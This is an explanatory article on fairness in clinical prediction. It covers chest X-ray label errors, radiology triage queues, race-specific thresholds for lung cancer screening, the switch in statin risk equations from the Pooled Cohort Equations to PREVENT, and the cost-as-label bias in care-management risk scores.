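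### A radiologist checks the labels

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the labels were right, which none of the training methods could do. A computer program had labelled the hundreds of thousands of Boston images, using a set of rules to decide which conditions the radiologists' written reports mentioned. The team took 1,200 reports that the program had labelled "no finding", about 200 for each sex in each of three racial or ethnic groups. One of the paper's authors, a board-certified radiologist, then read each report.

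The radiologist agreed with the program on only 64.1% of the 1,200 reports that were supposed to describe a normal X-ray, and the other 430 or so described something abnormal. Label quality did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it did by age. The labels were best for patients aged 18 to 40 and worst for those over 80, who also had the lowest AUC.

This label bias affects both training and testing. A classifier learns from the wrong labels that some diseased lungs are normal, most often from images of older patients. If it correctly detects disease in a mislabelled image, the test counts that as an error. A fairness penalty that uses these labels equalises the classifier's agreement with the program, not its ability to find disease. Better labels might narrow the gap between age groups by raising accuracy for older patients without lowering it for younger ones.

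The radiologist saw only the reports, so could not catch abnormalities that the original doctor had overlooked. Reports on older patients with several illnesses are also harder for a person to classify. The team checked only reports labelled "no finding", so it did not measure how often normal reports were wrongly labelled as abnormal.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the predictions with two outcomes that do not depend on reading a report, death in hospital and length of stay. Calibration did not differ significantly between groups when measured against the "no finding" labels, but it differed between age groups when measured against length of stay. They could not tell whether this difference came from faulty labels or from differences in how hospitals care for older people.

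### When the classifier orders the reading queue

A hospital can also use the classifier to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that patients whom the classifier wrongly calls healthy would then get lower priority and wait longer. In the 2024 study, Yang and colleagues expected models like theirs to be used for screening or triage. Because a radiologist's time is limited, moving one X-ray forward delays others, so ordering the queue is a decision about access to care.

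Suppose 100 X-rays are waiting, half from a better-served group and half from a worse-served group, and one radiologist needs three minutes to read each. Each group has 10 ill patients. The classifier flags 9 of the 10 ill patients in the better-served group and 6 of the 10 in the worse-served group, plus 3 healthy patients in each group. The radiologist reads the flagged X-rays first, in random order, and then the rest. The table gives the average time until the radiologist has read an ill patient's X-ray.

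| Rule | Better-served group | Worse-served group |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier, random order | 152 minutes | 152 minutes |
| Read flagged X-rays first | 48 | 93 |
| Ignore a third of the better-served group's flags | 87 | 87 |
| Lower the threshold for the worse-served group | 66 | 66 |

The classifier shortens the average wait for ill patients in both groups. But it misses five ill patients, four of them in the worse-served group. All five wait 183 minutes, longer than they would without the classifier.

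Ignoring a third of the better-served group's flags makes the average waits equal. If the classifier only labelled images, this would be pure levelling down. Here the worse-served group waits 6 minutes less because its flagged patients move up the queue, but the other group waits 39 minutes more. The last rule, which lowers the threshold for the worse-served group, also makes the waits equal, assuming that the lower threshold flags 9 ill patients and 12 healthy ones in that group. Ill patients in the worse-served group then wait 27 minutes less, and those in the better-served group wait 18 minutes more because of the extra false alarms. In detection, the lower threshold would not have harmed the better-served group.

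A rule that requires only equal waiting times is met whether everybody waits 87 minutes or 66, whereas max-min fairness favours 66. So even in zero-sum allocation, where Zong and colleagues advise putting group fairness first, a hospital has to consider how long everybody waits as well as whether the waits are equal.

If the radiologist reads the X-rays in order of score instead of sorting them into two piles, the penalty methods have a purpose that they lacked in labelling. They push the scores of ill patients in different groups towards the same distribution, which would give those patients similar places in the queue. However, the loss of AUC that Zhang and colleagues observed would place more healthy patients ahead of ill ones, so ill patients in every group would wait longer.

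Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues describe several problems with setting a separate threshold for each group. The number of thresholds multiplies when a hospital considers race, sex, age and insurance together, and some combinations contain too few patients to set a threshold reliably. Racial categories have unclear boundaries, and people may describe themselves differently at different times. If the classifier is less accurate for one group at every threshold, the hospital cannot equalise both false-positive and false-negative rates without deliberately worsening the results for another group.

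How much this matters depends on the workload. On a quiet night a radiologist may read every X-ray within minutes, so the order hardly matters. On a busy day, a patient whose pneumothorax the classifier missed could wait for hours. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured errors, not waiting times, so their figures do not show how long the delays would be. A hospital could record the waits. It could also apply the idea of a minimum rate to the queue by setting a maximum wait for every X-ray, whatever the classifier's score.

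## Lung cancer screening and statins: one threshold or one per group

A low-dose CT scan, which builds a picture of the lungs from many X-rays, can find lung cancer early enough to treat. Statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, can prevent a first heart attack or stroke. Patients in a radiologist's queue compete for time, but in the United States, giving one person a CT scan or a statin rarely prevents another person from getting one. Offering either is therefore a detection decision, and the threshold can be set at the point where the scan or drug starts to do the patient more good than harm. Researchers disagree about whether that point should be the same for every racial group.

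### When a scan becomes worthwhile

Let p be the chance that a person has lung cancer. If the person has it, a scan brings a benefit B through earlier treatment. If not, it brings a harm H, made up of the cost, time off work, worry and sometimes a biopsy after a false alarm. The scan is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

At the threshold t the two sides are equal, which gives

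H/B = t/(1 − t).

For a threshold of 2%, H/B is 0.02/0.98, or 1/49. Recommending scans for everyone with a risk of at least 2% therefore implies that finding one cancer is worth 49 needless scans. Of 1,000 people whose risk is exactly 2%, 20 have cancer and 980 do not, so the benefit of scanning them all equals the harm.

A panel that has settled on B and H can use the equation to calculate t, and a reader who knows only the t in a guideline can work backwards to the trade-off between B and H. A threshold of 20%, for instance, implies that finding one case is worth only four false alarms.

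Net benefit applies the same trade-off to a whole screening strategy. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, define it in a form equivalent to

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives and N is the number of people considered. Suppose that 30 people in 1,000 have lung cancer and the threshold is 2%. Scanning everybody finds 30 cancers at the price of 970 needless scans, which cancel out 970/49, or about 20, of them. The net benefit is equivalent to 10 cancers found. If a risk model selects 500 people, 26 of whom have cancer, the 474 needless scans cancel out about 10 cancers and the net benefit is 16. The model does better than scanning everybody, even though it misses four cancers.

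A person's racial group appears in neither formula. If a predicted risk of 2% corresponds to an actual risk of 2% in every group, and the benefit of finding a cancer and the harm of a needless scan are the same across groups, then a threshold of 2% gives every group its highest net benefit. Pfohl and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. As Paulus and Kent noted, sensitivity and specificity will still differ between groups with different rates of illness.

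### Group thresholds for lung screening

Coots, Linn and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, worked out what would happen if each racial group had its own threshold. They used data from the National Lung Screening Trial, which enrolled about 54,000 Americans at high risk of lung cancer between 2002 and 2004. They estimated each person's risk with the Lung Cancer Risk Assessment Tool, which uses race, age, smoking history, family history and education. Researchers recommend a 2% threshold with this tool.

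In the table, "cancers missed" means the share of people with lung cancer whose predicted risk falls below 2%.

| Group | Share of people above 2% | Threshold that equalises screening rates | Cancers missed at 2% | Threshold that equalises cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 2.0% | 13% | 2.1% |
| Black | 74% | about 2.6% | 10% | 2.3% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 1.2% | 44% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 35% | 1.2% | 28% | 1.3% |

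Equal screening rates (demographic parity) would mean scanning 62% of every group. Hispanic and Asian people with risks between 1.2% and 2% would then get scans expected to do them more harm than good. Of 1,000 people with a risk of 1.5%, 15 have cancer, but the harm of needlessly scanning the other 985 equals the benefit of finding about 20 cancers. Black people with risks between 2% and 2.6% would lose scans expected to help them. Of 1,000 people with a risk of 2.3%, 23 have cancer, and the harm of the needless scans equals the benefit of finding only about 20. The policy would harm some members of all three minority groups and leave screening unchanged for White people.

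Equalising the share of cancers missed would bring it to about 15% in each group. Hispanic and Asian people at low risk would again get scans they are better off without. Higher thresholds would raise the share missed from 10% to 15% for Black people and from 13% to 15% for White people. This is levelling down, because nobody else gains from the scans these two groups lose.

A programme could avoid those losses by lowering the thresholds for Hispanic and Asian people and leaving the others at 2%. This would find more cancers without taking screening away from anyone. But if 2% is the right threshold, screening would on average do the added people more harm than good, because most of them have no cancer and would still bear the harms of the scan.

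The rule misses 44% of cancers in Hispanic people and 10% in Black people, so supporters of equal rates will argue that it cannot be serving both groups well. The model did do a poor job of singling out Hispanic people who developed cancer, since it estimated many of their risks at below 2%. Fixing that requires better information about who is at risk. A lower threshold would pick up missed cases, but most of the people it added would be healthy. The figures for Hispanic and Asian people also rest on little data, because about 90% of the trial's participants were White.

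A gap between groups in cancers missed can also be a sign of a real fault in the rule. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends yearly scans without using a risk model. Its criteria cover people aged 50 to 80 who have smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 years and who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. Studies that Coots and colleagues review found that these criteria leave out a larger share of Black people with lung cancer than of White people with it, so some researchers want to lower the smoking requirement.

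Coots and colleagues object that this reasoning does not account for differences in risk between groups. But Black men have the highest rate of lung cancer in the country, and if a Black smoker has a higher risk than a White smoker with the same history, a single smoking requirement means that Black people must meet a higher risk threshold. A common 2% threshold would then also bring more Black people into screening. The two sides would support similar changes for different reasons, and would disagree about further changes only once everyone above 2% was eligible.

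### What the argument assumes

The case for one threshold depends on accurate risk estimates, so it is also a case for using the most accurate model available, which may be one that includes race. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) removed race from the lung cancer tool by averaging its predictions over the racial groups a person might belong to. Judged against the original tool, the race-free version underestimated risk for Black people and overestimated it for Hispanic and Asian people. Applying a 2% threshold to the race-free estimates therefore sets a higher threshold in practice for Black people and a lower one for Hispanic and Asian people.

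Many researchers object to risk models that include race because they fear these models encourage doctors to treat race as biology, when it mostly stands in for things like access to care and exposure to carcinogens. Defenders of the models often agree that race is a proxy, but they argue that a doctor who lacks direct measures of those things will misjudge a patient's risk if race is left out.

The case for one threshold also assumes that B and H are the same for everyone, or at least unrelated to group, which Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. If a needless scan did twice as much harm in one group, H/B would be 2/49 and the right threshold for that group would be about 3.9%. If an early diagnosis brought one and a half times the usual benefit, the threshold would fall to about 1.3%. Different thresholds for different groups can therefore be correct, but only when the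 scan's benefits or harms differ between the groups, and a difference in screening rates is not enough.

If the formula uses each person's actual costs, it can give poorer people a higher threshold and fewer scans, because a day off work for a scan costs more to someone without paid leave. Most people would rather pay for the day off than scan poorer people less. The formula treats H as fixed, although a screening programme can often reduce it.

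Two people with the same 2% risk may also disagree about whether finding one cancer is worth 49 needless scans, and a doctor can respect both answers by discussing the scan with each of them. A guideline's threshold is a starting point for that discussion, so people slightly above or below it have little reason to feel bound by it.

Another dispute is over what the model should predict. The Lung Cancer Risk Assessment Tool predicts who will develop lung cancer, while LYFS-CT predicts how many years of life a person would gain from screening. Years gained are closer to the benefit B, since finding a tumour in a 55-year-old usually adds more life than finding one in a 79-year-old. But Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy than White Americans, and researchers attribute the gap largely to social conditions such as income and where people live. A model that predicts years gained,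 particularly a race-aware one, can therefore predict less benefit from finding the same tumour in a Black patient than in a White patient.

Finding a cancer might add an average of 10 years of life in one group and 8 in another. A person in the first group with a 2% risk would then expect to gain 0.2 years, but a person in the second would need a 2.5% risk to expect the same gain. Critics say the life-years target has label bias, because it measures deprivation along with the value of the scan. Its supporters can answer that the shorter life expectancy is real, however unjust, and that a smaller benefit is less likely to outweigh the harms of the scan.

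The strength of the objection depends on why the predicted years of life differ. If a patient has severe heart disease, her doctor needs to know that an early cancer diagnosis may add little to her life. If the model gives a healthy Black woman fewer years only because of her group's average, it underestimates what she would gain. Replacing race with direct measures of health would remove some of that error. Predicting only cancer avoids the problem, but it gives finding a tumour at 55 the same value as finding one at 79.

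### Statin models trained for equal errors

Doctors base statin decisions on a patient's ten-year risk of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease (ASCVD), meaning a heart attack or stroke caused by fatty deposits in the arteries. From 2013, US guidelines advised estimating this risk with the Pooled Cohort Equations, a race-aware model with separate equations for Black women, White women, Black men and White men. The guidelines advised doctors to consider a statin at a risk of 7.5% and a high-intensity statin at 20%.

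The threshold for a preventive drug is derived slightly differently from the threshold for a scan. A statin lowers a person's risk by a roughly constant proportion, which Pfohl and colleagues put at 27.5% over ten years for a moderate dose. For people with a risk of 7.5%, this is a reduction of about two percentage points, so treating 48 of them for ten years prevents about one heart attack or stroke. A threshold of 7.5% therefore implies that preventing one such event just makes up for the side effects, cost and inconvenience of 48 people taking tablets for ten years.

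Developers have tried to equalise the error rates of risk models across groups, as researchers have done with chest X-rays. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, tested this approach on records from Stanford's hospitals, a large US insurance database and an intensive care unit in Boston, predicting outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay and readmission within 30 days. For each of 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic, they penalised models for violating demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds, increasing the penalty in ten steps.

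The penalties usually narrowed the gap they targeted, but predictions got worse within nearly every group. In one case, a strong penalty meant to equalise predictions for men and women who were later readmitted left the predictions further apart than no penalty did.

The Stanford readmission model also shows the difference between calibration and discrimination. Without any penalty, its average predictions were close to the actual readmission rates for both Black and Asian patients, but its AUC was 0.66 for Black patients and 0.78 for Asian patients. It was about right on how often Black patients returned to hospital but poor at identifying which of them would. Adding a penalty to make the groups' scores match gave it no new information for identifying those patients.

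Pfohl and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to statins, where a known threshold let them calculate how much patients would gain or lose. Using insurance records of people aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin prescriptions, they trained models to predict ASCVD within ten years. They compared ordinary training on everyone with training a separate model for each group, penalising gaps between groups, and focusing on the worst-served group.

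After the researchers adjusted each model's threshold for calibration errors, ordinary training did at least as well as any alternative for every group. Some alternatives were slightly ahead before that adjustment because they were better calibrated near the threshold. Even the methods that aim for max-min fairness did not give the worst-served group a higher adjusted net benefit. Ordinary training came closer than these methods to their goal of doing as well as possible for the worst-served group, so this is a finding about training methods and doesn't count against the goal.

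A small equalised odds penalty improved calibration, because the ordinary model had slightly overestimated risk for every group. As the penalty grew, AUC fell in every group. At the strongest settings the predictions bunched around the average, so estimates were too high for people at low risk and too low for people at high risk, and net benefit fell for every racial group. Most of that loss came from the distorted estimates, and the researchers could recover much of it by moving the thresholds to match the real risks. The groups' error rates then diverged again, so a hospital could not use the model to get both equal error rates and treatment at the right level of risk.

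Treatment guidelines tell doctors to act at particular risk percentages, so the distortion directly affects care. In data from six long-running US heart studies, covering 25,619 people, an equalised odds penalty barely changed a statin model's AUC but greatly changed the actual risk at its treatment thresholds. People with a score of 7.5% had an actual risk of about 4%, and those with a score of 20% had an actual risk of about 44%. A doctor following the guideline with this model would have given statins to many people whose risk was below 7.5% and withheld high-intensity treatment from people whose risk was far above 20%. The 44% estimate is imprecise because few people had risks that high, but the low end of its range is still about 33%.

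Recalibrating the model separately for each group had the opposite effect at the 7.5% threshold. People who scored 7.5% then had an actual risk very close to 7.5%, but the groups' rates of missed cases differed more than before. An auditor who compared only error rates would have preferred the model that selected the wrong people for treatment.

### From the Pooled Cohort Equations to PREVENT

Even without a fairness penalty, the Pooled Cohort Equations estimated risk poorly. They were based on studies that enrolled people between 1968 and 1990, and since then fewer Americans have smoked and treatment has improved. Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, cite evidence that the equations overestimate today's ten-year risk by 40% to 80%. A patient whose estimated risk was 7.5% might really have had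 a risk of about 4% or 5%.

In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced a replacement called PREVENT (Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events), a set of equations that do not use race. The equations draw on records of more than three million recent patients. They add kidney function and body mass index to the usual inputs, which include age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and smoking. Doctors can also enter a measure of deprivation based on the patient's zip code. The equations cover ages 30 to 79 and estimate risk over 10 and 30 years.

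PREVENT gives lower risk estimates than the older equations, so keeping the old threshold would have made many people ineligible for statins. Among 50,123 patients at primary care clinics run by Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, the average estimate was 3.6% with PREVENT and 7.5% with the older equations, according to *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*. Among patients not already taking statins, switching equations without changing the threshold cut eligibility by 78%. Two national analyses estimated the reduction at 14 to 17 million adults.

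The current US guideline, published in March 2026 by the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, adopts PREVENT and lowers the thresholds. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, set out the new rules for adults without known heart disease:

- At a ten-year risk of 5% or more, doctors should recommend a statin, or another drug that lowers cholesterol.
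- At 3% to just under 5%, a statin is reasonable after a discussion between doctor and patient.
- Below 3%, a statin is still reasonable for people aged 30 to 59 whose 30-year risk is 10% or more, or whose LDL ("bad") cholesterol is 160 to 189 mg/dL.

Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026), a condensed version of the guideline, gives two reasons for the lower thresholds. PREVENT's risk estimates are 40% to 50% lower than the older ones, and trials found that statins do more good than harm from a ten-year risk of 3%. If statins reduce risk by 27.5%, preventing one event requires treating about 73 people at a 5% threshold and about 121 at 3%. The guideline therefore accepts treating more people per event prevented than a 7.5% threshold would have required if the older estimates had been accurate. However, it partly keeps the old policy, because many people with an old score of 7.5%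 had an actual risk near 5%.

In *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) used national health surveys of 24,199 adults to separate the effects of the new equations and the new thresholds. Switching to the PREVENT equations while keeping the 7.5% threshold removed 10.4 million people from the group who were taking statins or were firmly recommended to. Lowering the threshold to 5% added back 7.4 million, for a net loss of 3.0 million. If the count also includes people for whom a statin is only considered reasonable, the new guideline adds 20.8 million, mostly because of the 30-year rule.

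The changes differed by race. The table gives the change in the share of each group, in percentage points.

| Group | Taking or firmly recommended a statin | Also counting those for whom it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| White | −1.5 | +12.5 |
| Hispanic | −1.1 | +12.1 |
| Asian | −0.9 | +11.0 |

Other estimates of the expansion differ depending on whom they count. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports a study that found nearly 25 million newly eligible adults among untreated people without heart disease. Spitz and colleagues estimated 11.2 million, but their smaller sample represented only 77.8 million people. They also found that the 2025 blood pressure guideline, which adopted PREVENT with an adjusted threshold, barely changed the number of people eligible for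 treatment. The threshold is a separate choice from the equation, and adjusting it can offset much of the effect of a new equation.

Black adults lose the most in one column and gain the least in the other. Diao and colleagues think this is probably because the new equations leave out race, while the older ones assigned Black adults a higher starting risk. They worry that the change could widen an existing gap, because Black Americans die of cardiovascular disease more often than White Americans and already receive fewer of the statins that guidelines recommend for them. They suggest that doctors look at other risk factors and use scans for calcium in the heart's arteries when the decision is unclear, and the guideline allows for both.

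Coots and colleagues interpret similar figures differently. The older equations overestimated risk in every racial group, so some people who lost their recommendation may never have needed it. Most of those affected were near the threshold, where a statin has little net benefit. PREVENT's developers report that it is well calibrated for Black adults without using race. If they are right, a 5% estimate corresponds to a 5% risk for both Black and White patients, and the unequal changes in eligibility result from correcting an error. But if PREVENT underestimates risk for Black adults, the same changes would deny treatment to people who need it. Counts of who gains and loses eligibility cannot settle this, but recording how many patients in each group go on to have a heart attack or stroke could.

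Some doctors wanted race removed for other reasons. In *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (Undark, 2026), LaShyra Nolen, a resident in internal medicine, describes how the older calculator required her to guess or ask whether a patient was "Black, White, or other". She regards race as a social category with no scientific basis, and argues that the science became more accurate once race was removed. PREVENT also changed much else, including the data and several inputs, so its better accuracy does not show that removing race helped. Nolen's objection to the question does not depend on accuracy. A patient who has to state a race to get a heart check may trust the result less, which calibration does not measure.

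*Hyperlipidemia* (Carter, 2026), a review for family doctors, still lists both the older equations and PREVENT as valid. A doctor who applies the new 5% threshold to a score from the older equations could make a serious mistake. Someone with a risk of 6% on the older equations would typically score between 3% and 3.6% on PREVENT, which calls for a discussion, but the doctor would make a firm recommendation instead.

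### How much race adds to the decision

In their 2025 study, Coots and colleagues measured how much patients lose when a model leaves out race by comparing race-aware models for three diseases with the race-free versions they had made by averaging. Their measure of net benefit uses a slightly different scale from the one above but ranks models the same way. One unit is the benefit of treating or screening one person who has the disease, before subtracting the downsides of doing so.

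| Decision | Threshold | People given the same advice by both models | Net benefit of race-free model, per 10,000 people | Extra from race-aware model, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins for cardiovascular disease | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Preventive drugs for breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| CT scans for lung cancer | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The gain was largest for the groups whose risk the race-free model predicted worst, which were Black people for cardiovascular disease, Asian people for breast cancer and Hispanic people for lung cancer. Even for these groups, it was at most 17 per 10,000. The race-free predictions were badly calibrated in all three cases but led to almost the same decisions.

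In their review, Coots and colleagues trained two simple models on about 18,000 American adults to predict type 2 diabetes from age and body mass index, one with race and ethnicity and one without. People with a predicted risk above 1.5% would have a blood test. The race-free model underestimated risk for Asian people and overestimated it for White people. But both models gave 94% of people the same advice, and the race-aware model's total utility, measured relative to testing nobody, was only 0.2% higher than the race-free model's.

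The two models give the same advice to a person whose risk is far from the threshold, even if their risk estimates differ. People whose advice changes have little to gain or lose. A threshold of 1.5% implies that finding one case is worth about 66 needless tests. If the race-free model gives an Asian man a risk of 1.4% when his real risk is 1.8%, he misses a worthwhile test, but the expected loss is only about 0.003 of a found case. For a man with a 6% risk, the loss would be 15 times larger, but a model would miss him only if it estimated his risk at less than a quarter of its true value.

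Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, argue that the pattern comes from general statistical principles and is likely to hold for many other decisions based on risk. Anyone who calls race-free models dangerous for minority patients, or race-aware models indispensable, has to explain how a gain of two in 10,000 could be large. The pattern equally weakens claims that switching to race-free equations will transform the care of Black patients, at least where treatment is plentiful and the threshold is well chosen.

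Coots and colleagues made two choices that probably exaggerate what race contributes. They treated the race-aware models as correct, which favours those models, and they gave the race-free versions no substitutes for race. Developers of a new model can add variables such as kidney function or neighbourhood deprivation, as PREVENT's developers did. Coots and colleagues also assumed that treatment helps every group equally. If one group responds better to early treatment, the value of knowing a patient's group could be larger than they estimated. Varying the benefit by age made little difference to the results.

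The diabetes model's developers counted people as diabetic if a blood test in the survey showed it or if a doctor had ever told them so. Using only doctors' diagnoses would have missed people who rarely see a doctor, and the model would have underestimated risk in groups with poor access to care. The comparison between race-aware and race-free models would then have tested how well they predicted diagnosis rather than diabetes itself.

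A gain of 0.2% still has to outweigh the harms of using race, such as stigma and the suggestion that differences in health are innate. Coots and colleagues leave open how large those harms are. Since the gain is so small, a clinic could reasonably drop race from diabetes screening if its patients are offended by being asked their race, or keep it if they don't mind.

All of this holds only when the threshold is the point at which a patient has nothing to gain or lose. In the same 2025 study, Coots and colleagues considered a case in which only the quarter of people at highest cardiovascular risk could have statins, which would put the threshold at 12%. People just below that line would still benefit considerably from the drug, so misjudging their risk would do them much more harm. Using race would then raise the net benefit for Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from about 533 without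 it.

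## Care-management programmes: choosing who gets a limited number of places

Patients with several serious long-term illnesses often see many doctors, and sometimes nobody oversees their overall treatment. Many American health systems offer these patients a care-management programme, in which dedicated nurses coordinate their care and clinics keep extra appointments free for them. The staff are expensive, so giving one patient a place means turning another away. Choosing who gets in is an access decision, and in Paulus and Kent's terms it is positively polar, because patients are better off with a high score.

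Hospitals and insurers often use commercial risk scores to help fill these places. By industry estimates, they apply such scores to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, although the score predicted the outcome it was trained to predict about equally well for both groups.

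### A score that predicted spending

The score used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict total spending on the patient's care in the following year. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. For each patient above the 55th percentile, it sent the primary care doctor background information and asked whether the patient would benefit from a place.

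Using the score this way assumes that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme and will also cost the most. The second assumption is convenient because insurers already record spending accurately. Predicting cost was also standard practice, and the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they did it. Since one aim of the programmes is to save money, cost seemed a reasonable choice of label.

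Researchers outside a company can rarely see how a commercial score works, but this team had its inputs, label and output, and the patients' later medical records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, all insured, who had attended primary care between 2013 and 2015. The team checked how ill patients with the same score were and how much the hospital and other providers spent on them that year.

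Black and White patients with similar scores had similar spending. Average spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5% of scores. The score was therefore well calibrated for cost. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, about 26% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse control of diabetes, poorer kidney function and more severe anaemia than White patients with the same score.

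The score could predict cost accurately and still understate how ill Black patients were, because less money is spent on them than on other patients who are equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, spending was $1,801 a year lower for Black patients.

To measure how the score affected who got places, the researchers simulated replacing White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the line rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps used illnesses that doctors recorded after the score was calculated, so 46.5% shows the size of the fault, but no real score could be expected to achieve it.

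### Changing the label

The team then trained three models on the hospital's own data, using the same method and leaving out race each time. They changed only the label. One model predicted total spending, one avoidable spending (on emergency visits and hospital stays), and one how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
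|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the others. A developer could have defended any of them on accuracy alone, yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last. Avoidable spending has a particular advantage as a label because it matches what the programmes do, which is to prevent crises that put patients in hospital while spending on primary care and help at home goes up.

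After their analysis, the researchers contacted the company that made the score, which repeated the work on 3,695,943 insured patients and found the same fault. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same data, inputs and training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The change moved places from healthier White patients to sicker Black patients, so it did not level down. It also did not require the model to treat groups equally, unlike the penalties for chest X-ray classifiers.

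Doctors had corrected only a small part of the fault. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores. Human review can also introduce new differences. One scheme run by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, required clinics to score patients for care management and let clinicians adjust the scores. Morgan, Chivers and colleagues (2022) found that clinicians were slightly less likely to review the scores of their Black patients.

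It is hard to establish how many programmes still rank patients by cost in 2025 and 2026. Obermeyer and colleagues planned to help the company use a better label in a later version of its algorithm, but what hospitals now use may differ. Coots and colleagues, writing after the PREVENT heart-risk equations appeared in 2023, still describe predicting future spending as a common strategy. A hospital can ask its supplier which outcome its score predicts, and can repeat Obermeyer and colleagues' main test on its own records by comparing the health of Black and White patients with the same score.

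### Why a check of error rates would have missed it

Suppose a hospital has two groups of 100 patients. In group A, 20 people are seriously ill and all 20 have high medical costs. In group B, 30 people are seriously ill, but only 20 have high costs because the other 10 rarely get to see a doctor. A score that predicts cost perfectly will flag 20 people in each group.

An auditor who checks the score against cost will find a sensitivity of 100%, a false positive rate of zero and a positive predictive value of 100% in both groups. The score also satisfies demographic parity, because it selects 20% of each group. But it selects all 20 ill people in group A and only 20 of the 30 in group B. The other 10 count as correct negatives because their costs were low. Penalising unequal errors during training would change nothing, because the score makes no errors when judged against cost.

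In the real data, demographic parity would have been misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those scoring above the 97th percentile, so an auditor could have concluded that the score favoured them. Their share above that threshold was higher because they were sicker, but it was still too low for how sick they were. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) argues more generally that neither calibration nor equalised odds prevents a model from preserving a bias already present in the outcome.

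Suspecting that spending was a poor label for illness required knowing how illness leads to spending. A patient has to seek care, reach a clinic and receive treatment before an insurer pays for anything. Even insured patients may lack transport, childcare or time off work. Distrust can keep people away, and doctors may treat Black patients differently. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

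The hospital's records contained signs that cost understated Black patients' needs. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits a year than White patients (4.31 against 4.94) but nearly twice as many emergency visits (0.35 against 0.19). Their average spending was higher ($8,442 against $7,540), so the problem appears only when equally ill patients are compared.

In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) recommend drawing a diagram of causes and effects, including unrecorded factors, before training a model. Here the diagram would show that illness and access to care both affect the care a patient receives, which in turn affects spending. Data alone cannot show which diagram is right, so they want developers to work with social scientists and the people whom the model will affect. A patient who had put off seeing a specialist because of the bus journey could have pointed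 out the problem with using cost as the label.

The repaired label is still flawed because, as with diabetes screening, recorded diagnoses understate illness in people who rarely see a doctor. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits, so the 26% gap in illness may be an underestimate, and a model that predicts recorded conditions may keep some of the bias.

The sickest patients may also not benefit most from the programme. *Association of care management intensity with healthcare utilization* found that, in a programme for patients with any condition, more intensive help did not bring the reduction in healthcare use seen in structured programmes for particular diseases. If nurses can do little for some very ill patients, ranking by illness will waste some places. A better label would be the improvement each patient could expect from a place, which developers can estimate only by comparing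 similar patients with and without one.

### Which patients should come first

Even with a good measure of need, there may be too few places. The simplest policy is to rank everyone by predicted need and ignore groups. Coots and colleagues lean this way, since they judge a rule by its consequences and name label bias as the only one of their four fairness concerns that applies to care-management scores. Zong and colleagues' advice to put group fairness first in zero-sum decisions points the other way, but it leaves open which group criterion to use. The main candidates are these:

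| Rule | When its supporters think it fits |
|---|---|
| Equal sensitivity | Patients compete and the model decides their order |
| Equal predictive value or calibration | Staff can act on only a few flags and may start ignoring them |
| Demographic parity | Everyone wants a place and gains from it, whether ill or not |
| Priority to the group with the poorest health | Health was already unequal before the programme |

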